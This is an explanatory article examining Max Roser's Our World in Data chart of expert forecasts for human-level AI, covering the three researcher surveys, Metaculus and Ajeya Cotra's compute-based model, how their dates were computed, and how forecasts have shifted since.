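# Max Roser's Our World in Data article on when AI experts expect human-level AI

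## What the article said and how it presented the forecasts

Max Roser's *AI timelines* (Our World in Data, 2023) is about when experts expect artificial intelligence to match human abilities. Roser put three surveys of AI researchers, a forecast from the online forecasting community Metaculus and a study of computing trends by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into one chart for readers new to the subject. He wanted to know whether people who work on AI take the prospect of human-level AI seriously or dismiss it as science fiction.

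Roser started Our World in Data, a free online publication, in 2011. He now edits it, co-directs its team, and is a professor of practice at the University of Oxford. Most of the site consists of charts and articles on subjects such as poverty, health, population and energy. Its team believes that useful research is too often behind paywalls or hard to follow because of academic jargon, and tries to make it understandable to people who could act on it. AI fits with the work of Roser's research group, which also studies existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Max Roser*.

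Roser collected other people's forecasts for the article, which contains no new ones. His colleague Charlie Giattino worked out each expert's date from the survey data. Roser discloses in the acknowledgements that Giattino also co-authored one of the three surveys.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Roser chose human-level AI, which he describes as a machine, or a network of machines, that can carry out the same range of tasks as people, and so could do the work of a translator, doctor, teacher or driver. Each study he drew on has its own, stricter definition. In a companion Our World in Data piece, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, he warns that "human-level" may be a misnomer, because a machine at least as good as people at everything would be far better than them at many things. He also explains transformative AI, which researchers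 define by its effect, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Roser compared the forecasts by their "50% year", the year by which a person or group thinks there is an even chance that human-level AI will exist. Someone whose 50% year is 2061 thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2061.

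The article is dated 7 February 2023 on Our World in Data, but Roser says in the text that he was writing in November 2022. Singularity Hub, a technology news site, republished the piece on 18 December 2022, so a version was in circulation by then. Our World in Data's *Latest* feed nevertheless lists the article above the AI pieces from December. The World Economic Forum republished it in February 2023 as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. The three-month lag hardly matters for the surveys, but it might for Metaculus, since that community's 50% year dropped from 2058 to 2040 between March and July 2022.

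### The three charts

The first chart in Roser's Our World in Data article has one vertical line for each of 356 AI experts who answered a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in the summer of 2022. Each line marks the year by which that expert gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Roser annotated the chart to show that half of the answers fall before 2061 and nine in ten fall within a century of the survey, by about 2122.

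The first annotation means that half of the experts think the chance of human-level AI by 2061 is at least 50%, and the other half think it is lower.

Roser gives the median forecast, 2061, and also shows individual forecasts as lines, which show how widely the experts disagree. Readers could not see this from the median alone, because it could be the same whether every expert answered within a year or two of it or hardly anyone did. Many experts expect a 50% chance of human-level AI within the next few decades, others put that point much later, and a few think such machines will never exist. Four in ten put their 50% year between 2061 and about 2122.

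Roser plotted every respondent's forecast, which shows the spread more clearly than some other plots of these surveys have. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report from the group that runs the Grace survey, criticises earlier summary plots for drawing a random subset of responses, which gave no measure of the range of opinion. It recommends shading the middle half of the individual forecasts.

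He plotted only one point from each person's answer, though. The experts also gave years for much lower and much higher chances, and these years are often far apart. For example, Roser notes in a footnote that respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave, on average, a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2105. A thin line at 2060 doesn't show this 70-year range, so it is a mistake to read the chart as 356 people who are each confident in a different date.

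The second chart adds two older surveys, the one by Zhang and colleagues and one that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in 2018. Roser thought it helpful to look at several surveys because they worded the question and defined human-level AI differently. Despite these differences, the results were similar. Experts disagreed widely in all three surveys, and across them more than half gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point in the 2060s.

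The third chart adds two forecasts of a different kind. In November 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance of "artificial general intelligence" by 2040. Cotra, who worked for the nonprofit Open Philanthropy, had estimated in 2020 that transformative AI had an even chance of becoming possible and affordable by 2050, with more extreme scenarios at 2040 and 2090. In 2022 she moved her central estimate ten years earlier, and Roser plotted that revision too. He warned that the definitions differ "very much" and that Cotra's system would change the world far more than the one the Metaculus forecasters were predicting. Plotting the forecasts on one axis still encourages a direct comparison that the definitions do not quite support.

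Roser counted 1,128 people behind the big chart: 812 individual AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. The sum is odd because each expert has a line on the chart, while the 315 forecasters appear only through a pooled estimate and Cotra represents a whole study. The total is also right only if nobody answered more than one of the surveys. Since 356 of the experts come from the 2022 survey, the other 456 must come from the two older ones. This means that more than half of the expert answers in a chart dated 2023 were at least two and a half years old when Roser wrote. They predate the breakthroughs of spring 2022 that he connects with the drop in the Metaculus forecast.

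Roser gave the number of experts in the newest survey as 352 in the December 2022 version of the article, but the later page lists 356. The total is 1,128 in both versions.

### Two conclusions and their caveats

Roser drew two conclusions. The first is that there is no consensus and the uncertainty is high. Some experts think human-level AI is decades away, others think it probable within a few years or even months, and individual experts are unsure of their own dates. He stressed that the wait may be very long, but also that there may be little time to prepare. The second is that the experts nonetheless agree on the broad picture. Most of those who study the question, he wrote, see an even chance of transformative AI within the next 50 years, which would plausibly make it the biggest change in the lifetime of today's children.

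The chart clearly shows that the experts disagree. Their agreement is harder to establish, because the surveys asked about human-level AI and Roser's conclusion is about transformative AI. According to the companion article from Our World in Data, human-level AI would certainly transform the world, but AI might also do so without being human-level. If that is right, an expert who gives even odds of human-level AI by 2061 should give at least even odds of transformative AI by then, and the change of terms makes Roser's conclusion, if anything, cautious. But Grace and colleagues told their respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and a machine that could do every job would transform very little until people used it.

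Elsewhere in the article, Roser wrote more loosely that the "huge majority" of experts see an even chance of such technology "in the coming decades". In the newest survey, half of the experts saw an even chance by 2061, and the share becomes a huge majority only if "the coming decades" means about a century.

The respondents study AI, but it is also a stretch to say that they study when human-level AI will arrive. Roser points out that experts in a technology are not necessarily experts in its future. He cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others that found a poor record of experts forecasting their own fields. He also retells Wilbur Wright's recollection of telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. A footnote adds that the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford called the harnessing of atomic energy "moonshine".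 Both men expected too little of their own fields. Roser gives no example of an expert who expected too much, so a reader could conclude that experts usually err in this direction.

That caveat applies less to the other two forecasts. Metaculus scores its forecasters' performance, and Cotra had studied this question in detail. By late 2022 both forecast 2040, about twenty years earlier than the midpoint of the Grace survey. The definitions differ so much that the chart is only weak evidence that people who practise forecasting expect powerful AI sooner than people who build it.

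Another weakness, which Roser reported, is that experts answer two logically identical questions very differently depending on the wording. He also acknowledged in a footnote that the people who responded in 2022 may not represent everyone the survey team contacted. His stated conclusion from the surveys is more modest than the forecasts. He wrote that most AI experts take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. A wording effect of a few decades does little to weaken that conclusion, because it does not depend on any particular year.

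In another footnote, Roser said he thought research on timelines should also look at thresholds above 50%, such as 80%, and that he planned to include them in future updates of the article. There is a good case for this, since two experts who both see a 50% chance by 2050 may be a century apart on when they would be fairly sure. But low thresholds matter more for his warning about having little time to prepare, and those appear only in the footnote about the Zhang survey.

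Roser ended by arguing that public debate and decision-making at major institutions had not caught up with these forecasts. He wrote that discussions of the future of the climate, the economy or politics rarely gave transformative AI a central place and often left it out altogether, but he offered no measurement of this. The companion article includes some funding figures. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went in 2020 to the alignment problem, or how to keep a powerful AI system under human control, while companies invested $153 billion in AI. These figures are evidence of what funders neglected, but only indirect evidence of what the public discussed.

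### Reception and later history

Our World in Data lets anyone reuse its work with credit, and the article spread easily. On 7 February 2023, Aldred (2023) posted excerpts under the article's own title on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. The post reached a score of 101 but received only one comment, which praised the charts and recommended a review of AI timelines by the research group Epoch. In October 2024, a contributor uploaded the big chart, Roser's *When do experts expect Artificial General Intelligence*, to Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia. Editors of the English and German Wikipedias then used the chart, though its newest forecasts were almost two years old by then.

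A summary above the World Economic Forum's version of the article states that 90% of experts believe it is "plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within the next 100 years. This is less precise than the survey result, in which 90% of experts named a year within that century by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI. An expert whose 50% year is 2150 may well find 2100 plausible too, so the summary's figure doesn't follow from the survey.

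The promised update had not appeared by 25 November 2025, when an archived copy of the page still relied on the 2022 survey and had no 80% thresholds. Our World in Data's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, which includes work from as late as January 2025, lists the article under its February 2023 date and repeats its main claim that many AI experts see a real chance of human-level AI within the following decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next round of the survey behind the first chart. In that round, the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 (by the survey team's own averaging method) to 2047.

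## The three surveys of AI researchers in the chart

The three teams whose surveys appear in Roser's chart asked overlapping groups of AI researchers roughly the same question, but each team recruited them differently.

### Who answered, and what the question was

The newest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, also accounts for the most lines in the chart. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It split these authors at random between its own survey and another group's, then emailed about 4,271 people. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 (17%) replied. The team defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being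 human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Roser's chart includes complete answers from only 356 of the 738 respondents, partly because the questionnaire gave each person a random subset of questions and only some saw this one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists 461 usable answers to the same question. Roser does not say how he or Giattino screened the data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

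For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 replies (20%). Most people answered in September and October 2019, but some did so in March 2020 because a technical error had removed questions from their first questionnaire. The team obtained 289 usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in O*NET, a widely used database of what each occupation involves.

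Zhang's definition sets an easier target than Grace's. Machines may fail at almost a tenth of the tasks, and they only have to outperform a typical worker and don't have to be cheaper. The combined forecast still gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in Grace's survey three years later, though an easier target should be reached sooner. Either researchers had come to expect faster progress in between, or they pay little attention to the details of a definition. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered using Grace's stricter definition in 2016 to do so again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group is too small to show that views had changed.

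This is the survey Giattino co-wrote, but the conflict of interest seems slight because there were few surveys of this kind to choose from and its result is close to the others'.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached random attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018: ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. Roser used the version of their question that asked how many years it would be before AI systems could collectively do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 50 years, or 2068. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers treated as "never".

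They also asked about 50% and 90% of tasks, and about single systems able to do 90% or 99% of them. Roser and Giattino judged the 99% version most comparable with the other surveys. The median for 90% of tasks was only 25 years, which would have put this survey's result at about 2043. That version is arguably a better match for Zhang's threshold, while 99% is closer to Grace's "every task". The three surveys agree partly because Roser and Giattino chose the 99% version.

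The samples also overlap. Gruetzemacher's team recruited at ICML 2018, and Zhang's team wrote to researchers with papers at the same conference. In 2022, AI Impacts had a longer questionnaire for people who had already taken Zhang's survey. Some experts may therefore have more than one line in the chart.

### How an answer becomes a line

Many of the experts in the chart never gave a 50% year, because Grace's and Zhang's teams split their respondents at random between two forms of the question. Half received "fixed probabilities" and said in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received "fixed years" and gave the chance that the machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 in Zhang's main sample). Everyone in Gruetzemacher's survey got fixed probabilities.

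For each expert in the fixed-years half, an analyst has to fit a curve to the three answers and read the 50% year from it. This can involve a lot of guesswork when all three answers are below 50%. If an expert answers 10%, 20% and 40%, the 50% year comes after the last of the three dates, and how long after depends only on the shape of the curve. Answers that stay below 50% are common. In the group that Zhang and colleagues recontacted, 22 people answered the fixed-years form both times, and their median probability for 40 years ahead was 22% in 2016 and 10% in 2019.

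The survey teams use a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and the chance that the event happens within t years is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx.

The factor in front makes the curve level off at 100%, so the curve cannot represent an expert who thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never come. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round of Grace's survey, describes how the analysts pick the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the expert's three answers. Because they can adjust only two numbers, the curve usually misses some of the answers slightly.

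Our World in Data does not say which curve Giattino used for the chart. A gamma curve is a reasonable guess, since the Zhang survey used one. If the 2022 answers split evenly between the two forms, about 330 of the 812 expert lines depend on this undocumented curve. The median is fairly reliable, because an error in one expert's date affects it only if the error moves that date past the median. The position of a single late line is less reliable.

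### Two ways of finding the middle

Roser's 2061 is the median of the years by which each of the 356 experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance. AI Impacts instead averages the experts' whole probability curves, giving each equal weight, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the 2022 survey it got 36.6 years, or 2059, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* later gives as 2060.

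An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose three experts answer in 2022:

| Expert | 50% year | Chance by 2052 | Chance by 2062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 95% | 98% |
| Ben | 2062 | 40% | 50% |
| Chloe | 2122 | 15% | 22% |
| Together | Median: 2062 | Average: 50% | Average: 57% |

The median of the 50% years is 2062, but the averaged curve reaches 50% ten years earlier, because Ana is nearly certain by 2052 and Chloe gives some chance by then. The averaged curve can also reach 50% later than the median. If Ana's 50% year were 2055 and her chance by 2062 were 58%, the median would still be 2062, but the average chance by that year would be only 43%. Ben's 50% year is the median as long as one colleague's is earlier and the other's is later, while the averaged curve also depends on how confident each of them is.

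In the 2022 survey, the two methods gave dates within two years of each other, so Roser's choice hardly affected the headline date. Averaging the dates themselves would have been worse, because a few very late answers can pull the average much later. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the mean answer to the 99% question was 78 years, while the median was 50.

Zhang and colleagues used another method, drawing one curve from the median of all the experts' shapes and the median of all their scales. They had planned to average the curves as Grace's team did, but switched because of evidence that the new method forecasts more accurately and is less sensitive to outliers. The switch made little difference to their own 50% year. Applied to the 2016 data, the new method gave 2058, while averaging had given 2061.

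The 2016 survey's averaged forecast is easy to confuse with Roser's figure, which is the median of the 2022 answers. Both are 2061, but they are different statistics from different years.

### How the wording moves the date

The wording of the question affects the forecasts far more than the method of averaging does. In Zhang's survey, the 50% year was 2070 for people who were given years and asked for probabilities, and 2050 for people who were given probabilities and asked for years. Both forms cover points on the same curve, so in principle they should lead to the same date. Roser read a similar gap, 2068 against 2054, off a chart from the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues seem to misread their regression when they describe the fixed-probabilities forecasts as 57% shorter. The coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a reduction of about 43%, which fits better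 with waits of roughly 31 years for fixed probabilities and 51 years for fixed years.

Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts. The chart mixes the two, so some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from how they were asked. Gruetzemacher's survey uses only the form that tends to produce earlier dates, so its median might have been later than 2068 if it had used both.

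A second wording effect is much larger. Grace's team asked a smaller random group about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2016 the 50% year was 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for FAOL. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2016 FAOL year as 2138 in an appendix but 2136 in its main text. The 2022 figures, which AI Impacts had not calculated when Roser wrote, are 2060 and 2164, so the gap grew from 77 years to 104.

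Answers about single jobs are just as hard to reconcile. In 2016 the HLMI group gave machines a 50% chance of doing everything within 45 years. But according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents expected the job of AI researcher alone to take between 80 and 124 years to automate, depending on whether they had studied in Europe, Asia or North America.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may well have made them think about the hardest cases, which are easy to overlook when considering something as abstract as "every task". The HLMI question was also the only one with an instruction to assume no major disruption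 to science.

Roser reports the 77-year gap in his notes at the end of the article, but his chart shows only answers to the task questions. Nine in ten of the HLMI answers in the 2022 survey fall before 2122. If the chart used the FAOL answers instead, the survey's median would probably be far later than that, and it would be hard to say that most experts see an even chance of human-level AI within 50 years. The 2164 figure comes from averaged curves, so the median of the individual dates could be somewhat different.

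There were good reasons to plot HLMI, since more people answered that question and the other two surveys also included questions about tasks. But these reasons don't make it the more accurate forecast, and AI Impacts had warned on its results page that the HLMI figure was probably low compared with an overall estimate from the survey. Roser's choice was not unusual, as AI Impacts later reported evidence that HLMI numbers have circulated far more widely than FAOL numbers. A note on the chart giving the 2138 date would have been enough to warn readers. Even the 2022 FAOL forecast gave a 10% chance by 2050, which supports his more modest conclusion that experts take the prospect seriously.

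### The people who did not reply

More than four in five of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2022 did not reply. If people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply, the chart would overrepresent their opinions.

In his footnote on this problem, Roser notes that the 2016 and 2019 teams compared their respondents with random samples of people who had not replied, and found only small differences. The differences were somewhat larger than that suggests, and respondents were more junior in both surveys. In 2016, they averaged about 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. In Zhang's survey, a third of respondents were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. This probably didn't change the forecast dates much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted HLMI forecasts in 2016. Forecasts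 did vary greatly with the region where people had studied (30 years for Asia, 74 for North America), but respondents and non-respondents were similar in this respect.

Katja Grace replied to the objection on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mainly addresses the 2023 survey and the suspicion that worried researchers inflate its estimates of extinction risk, but much of the argument also applies to dates. Grace considers the 2023 response rate of 15% normal for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, and rates of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions, and the team paid $50 to attract those with no special interest. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. Researchers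 who had studied in Asia replied less often than average and expected HLMI sooner, so their underrepresentation makes the forecasts too late.

This defence is somewhat weaker for the 2022 survey in Roser's chart. Only 73% of respondents finished it, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the 10% benchmark is for mailing lists about five times as long. Grace also concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see how much the results change.

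The oldest of the three surveys gives the worry some support. Of the 164 people who completed Gruetzemacher and colleagues' questionnaire, 45 came from the Prague conference on human-level AI, and their dates for the 99% question were roughly half as far in the future as those of the other respondents. People interested in the subject seem to give earlier forecasts. But Grace's surveys probably include too few enthusiasts to affect the results much. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If the earliest tenth of the 2022 answers came from enthusiasts who should not have been included, removing them would move the median from the 50th percentile of the original answers to the 55th, which is later than 2061 but still well before 2122.

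## The Metaculus and Cotra forecasts, then and now

The other two forecasts in Roser's chart are from Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra. The Metaculus date depends on how the site combines its users' forecasts and on a list of tests that an AI system has to pass. Cotra's date depends on a long calculation about computing power. Neither forecast comes from a survey, so low response rates are not a problem for them.

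### How Metaculus arrives at one date

Metaculus asks each forecaster for a probability curve over all possible dates rather than a single year. It averages the latest curve from each forecaster and takes the community's 50% year from the result. AI Impacts does much the same with its survey answers, but Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. The nth curve, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n.

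Roser counted 315 forecasters. With that many curves, this rule gives the newest 100 about 96% of the weight, so the community figure can drop sharply without most forecasters changing their minds.

Metaculus scores its forecasters, but it can't score their forecasts on this question until the system exists or the question closes, which is scheduled for December 2199. Their track record comes from other questions with much nearer dates.

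The question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single unified software system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, with text, images and audio files allowed, as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, explains;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
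- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, at the first attempt.

"Unified" means that the same system must, for example, be able to explain its exam answers and describe its progress on the model car. The criteria do not test whether the system can do a job, what it costs to run or how it affects the world.

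Metaculus must have revised the tests at least once, because it opened the question in August 2020 and APPS only appeared in 2021. It has also changed the title. When Roser quoted the question in November 2022, it referred to "Artificial General Intelligence", a term still in the page's web address. The title now refers to a "general AI system", which avoids a contested label, but the question still resolves according to the tests.

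### From 2058 to 2030

| When | Community's 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2058 | about 36 |
| July 2022 | 2040 | about 18 |
| November 2022 | 2040 | about 18 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 or later | April 2030 | about 3.5 |

The 2022 figures are from Our World in Data. Roser was inconsistent about the size of the drop that year. He wrote in the main text that the wait had shortened by "about a decade" in the spring, but the dates in his footnote are 18 years apart.

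Since then, the forecast has moved both earlier and later. It had already reached April 2030 by February 2025, but by July it was back at 2033, according to AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*. In late October it was June 2033, according to the page of a related question by a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020). The forecasters had also become less certain. The middle half of the combined curve widened from between October 2026 and April 2038 in February to between October 2028 and June 2045 in October.

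A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 shows a forecast of September 2032. The latest Metaculus forecast, from about 1,900 forecasters, is 15 April 2030. It must date from 10 November 2026 or later, because the page links to an article published that day. Despite the AI progress in between, the forecast date is only eleven days later than it was in February 2025. AI systems have become so good at exam questions and programming that the date is probably still as late as 2030 because of the robotics test and the long Turing test.

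### How Cotra got to 2050

Cotra described a "virtual professional" as an example of transformative AI. This program could do roughly everything an educated person can do remotely from a computer, a hundred times faster and at no greater cost. She assumed that developers would train it with the kinds of methods available in 2020.

Cotra began with the human brain and estimated how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need each second to match it. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵, but she called measuring the brain this way "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

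She then estimated how much computation it would take to train the program, using six hypotheses she called anchors. The "lifetime anchor" is the computation a brain performs up to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for roughly 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. The "evolution anchor" is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra treated this as something like an upper bound.

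Three anchors between these extremes assume a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as the brain does. For these,

training computation = F × H × D,

where F is the computation needed to run the network for one second, D is the number of examples it must learn from, and H is how many seconds it has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra estimated D from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size. The three anchors differ in H, from seconds to years. A sixth uses the size of the human genome to set the number of adjustable values in the network. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

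Finally, she projected when someone could afford the training. The chance that it is affordable by year y is

P(y) = Pr[ R(y) ≤ S(y) × h(y) ],

where R is the training computation required, which falls as algorithms improve, S is the most that anyone would spend on training one system, and h is the number of operations a dollar buys. All three change over time, and Cotra extrapolated them from past trends.

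Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the probabilities in Cotra's central scenario as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. An Astral Codex Ten summary of Cotra's report has the probability reaching 50% in 2052, so the 2050 in Roser's chart seems to be rounded. These are probabilities that the computation needed for transformative AI will be affordable, rather than that transformative AI will exist. Cotra thought her model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI existing in the first few years, when data or testing could still hold developers back, and underestimate it in the long run, when someone might have found a different route. She was willing to use the model as a rough guide for 10 to 50 years ahead.

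The 2040 and 2090 in Roser's chart are the years when the probability reaches 50% under Cotra's "most aggressive plausible" and "most conservative plausible" assumptions. They are easy to misread as a range that probably contains the true date, but her uncertainty about the date was wider. Even her central scenario gives a 10% chance by 2031 and leaves more than 20% for after 2100.

Hadshar's article also shows how much the result depends on the last step. She and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, but kept Cotra's brain-based estimate of the training requirement. The chance by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the year when the chance reaches 50% moved 30 years later, to about 2080.

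In 2022, Cotra moved the year by which she saw a 50% chance of transformative AI to 2040, partly because she now had a somewhat lower bar in mind for it, centred on automating AI research. The two Cotra forecasts in Roser's chart therefore differ partly in what counts as transformative AI.

### What Cotra and her successors expect now

In a 2023 discussion, Cotra gave 2036 as her 50% year, while two other forecasters gave 2027 and 2073. She now works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and has twice in 2026 described progress as faster than forecasters expected. In January she forecast that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By 5 March she had abandoned that forecast, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A model released in February had reached about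 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours, and her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

Her latest view dates from 6 November 2026 and responds to a METR investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much the researchers' labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by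 the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on roughly ten times because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. That is far earlier than 2050, though it would not belong on Roser's chart because it isn't the year by which she puts the odds at 50%. METR redacted much of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the extrapolation's starting point.

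The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has gone further by giving dates. Its forecasters build on Cotra's approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits her with expressing improvements in algorithms as an equivalent increase in computing power, and describes later models that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The project no longer uses the brain to decide how much computation is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

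In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, with individual medians from May to November. AI reaches this level, by their definition, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

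Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put his median date for a superhuman AI researcher just before 2029. The METR report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance for that month. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date was February 2027. A model that has just been this far off is a weak basis for a date so near, and they could not establish why it had been wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

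This group's dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the date earlier again.

A superhuman AI researcher is a much narrower target than Cotra's transformative AI. It only has to be good at AI research, while a virtual professional has to be able to do almost any job people do at a computer. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to transformative AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and that progress elsewhere may have to wait for data from other fields. This seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't show that the wait would be long.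 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Different events on one time axis

Roser had good reasons to combine unlike forecasts. Researchers had no agreed definition of human-level AI, so a chart limited to identical targets would have contained a single survey. General readers mostly want to know the overall range, and the big chart quickly shows that groups using different methods all saw a serious chance of very powerful AI this century. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer some support for reading the forecasts together in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They found that forecast dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and computing models, whichever definition people used.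 They also concluded that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training and the same data still differ widely.

But Sarma and colleagues also found that the dates vary enormously with the definition. In an example from Hadshar's article, superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 of an AI that passes a list of tests similar to Metaculus', yet in a later survey they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much.

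Either the Metaculus target or Cotra's could be reached first. A virtual professional could transform the economy without being able to build a model car, and a system that passes all four Metaculus tests could be too slow or expensive to transform anything. Roser warns that Cotra's system would have much more impact, which suggests that hers is usually the harder target. If so, the two forecasts in his chart disagree even though both give 2040, because Cotra expected the bigger change by that date.

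Roser closes by saying that most of the people he counted see an even chance of "transformative AI systems" within 50 years. That wording fits Cotra's forecast by definition, and it fits the surveys if people put the machines to use. It doesn't fit the Metaculus forecast, which is about passing tests. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world, a view that Roser's wording doesn't account for. His majority doesn't depend on Metaculus, though, because most of the people he counted come from the surveys, whose medians all fall within the 50 years.

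An updated chart would have the same problem. It would show Metaculus' 2030 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 as a disagreement of about three years, even though someone could consistently believe both forecasts. The Metaculus system has to control a robot and its date allows for a deliberate slowdown, while the AI Futures Project's system only has to do AI research and its date assumes no major slowdown.

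## What later surveys found and how the forecasts have fared

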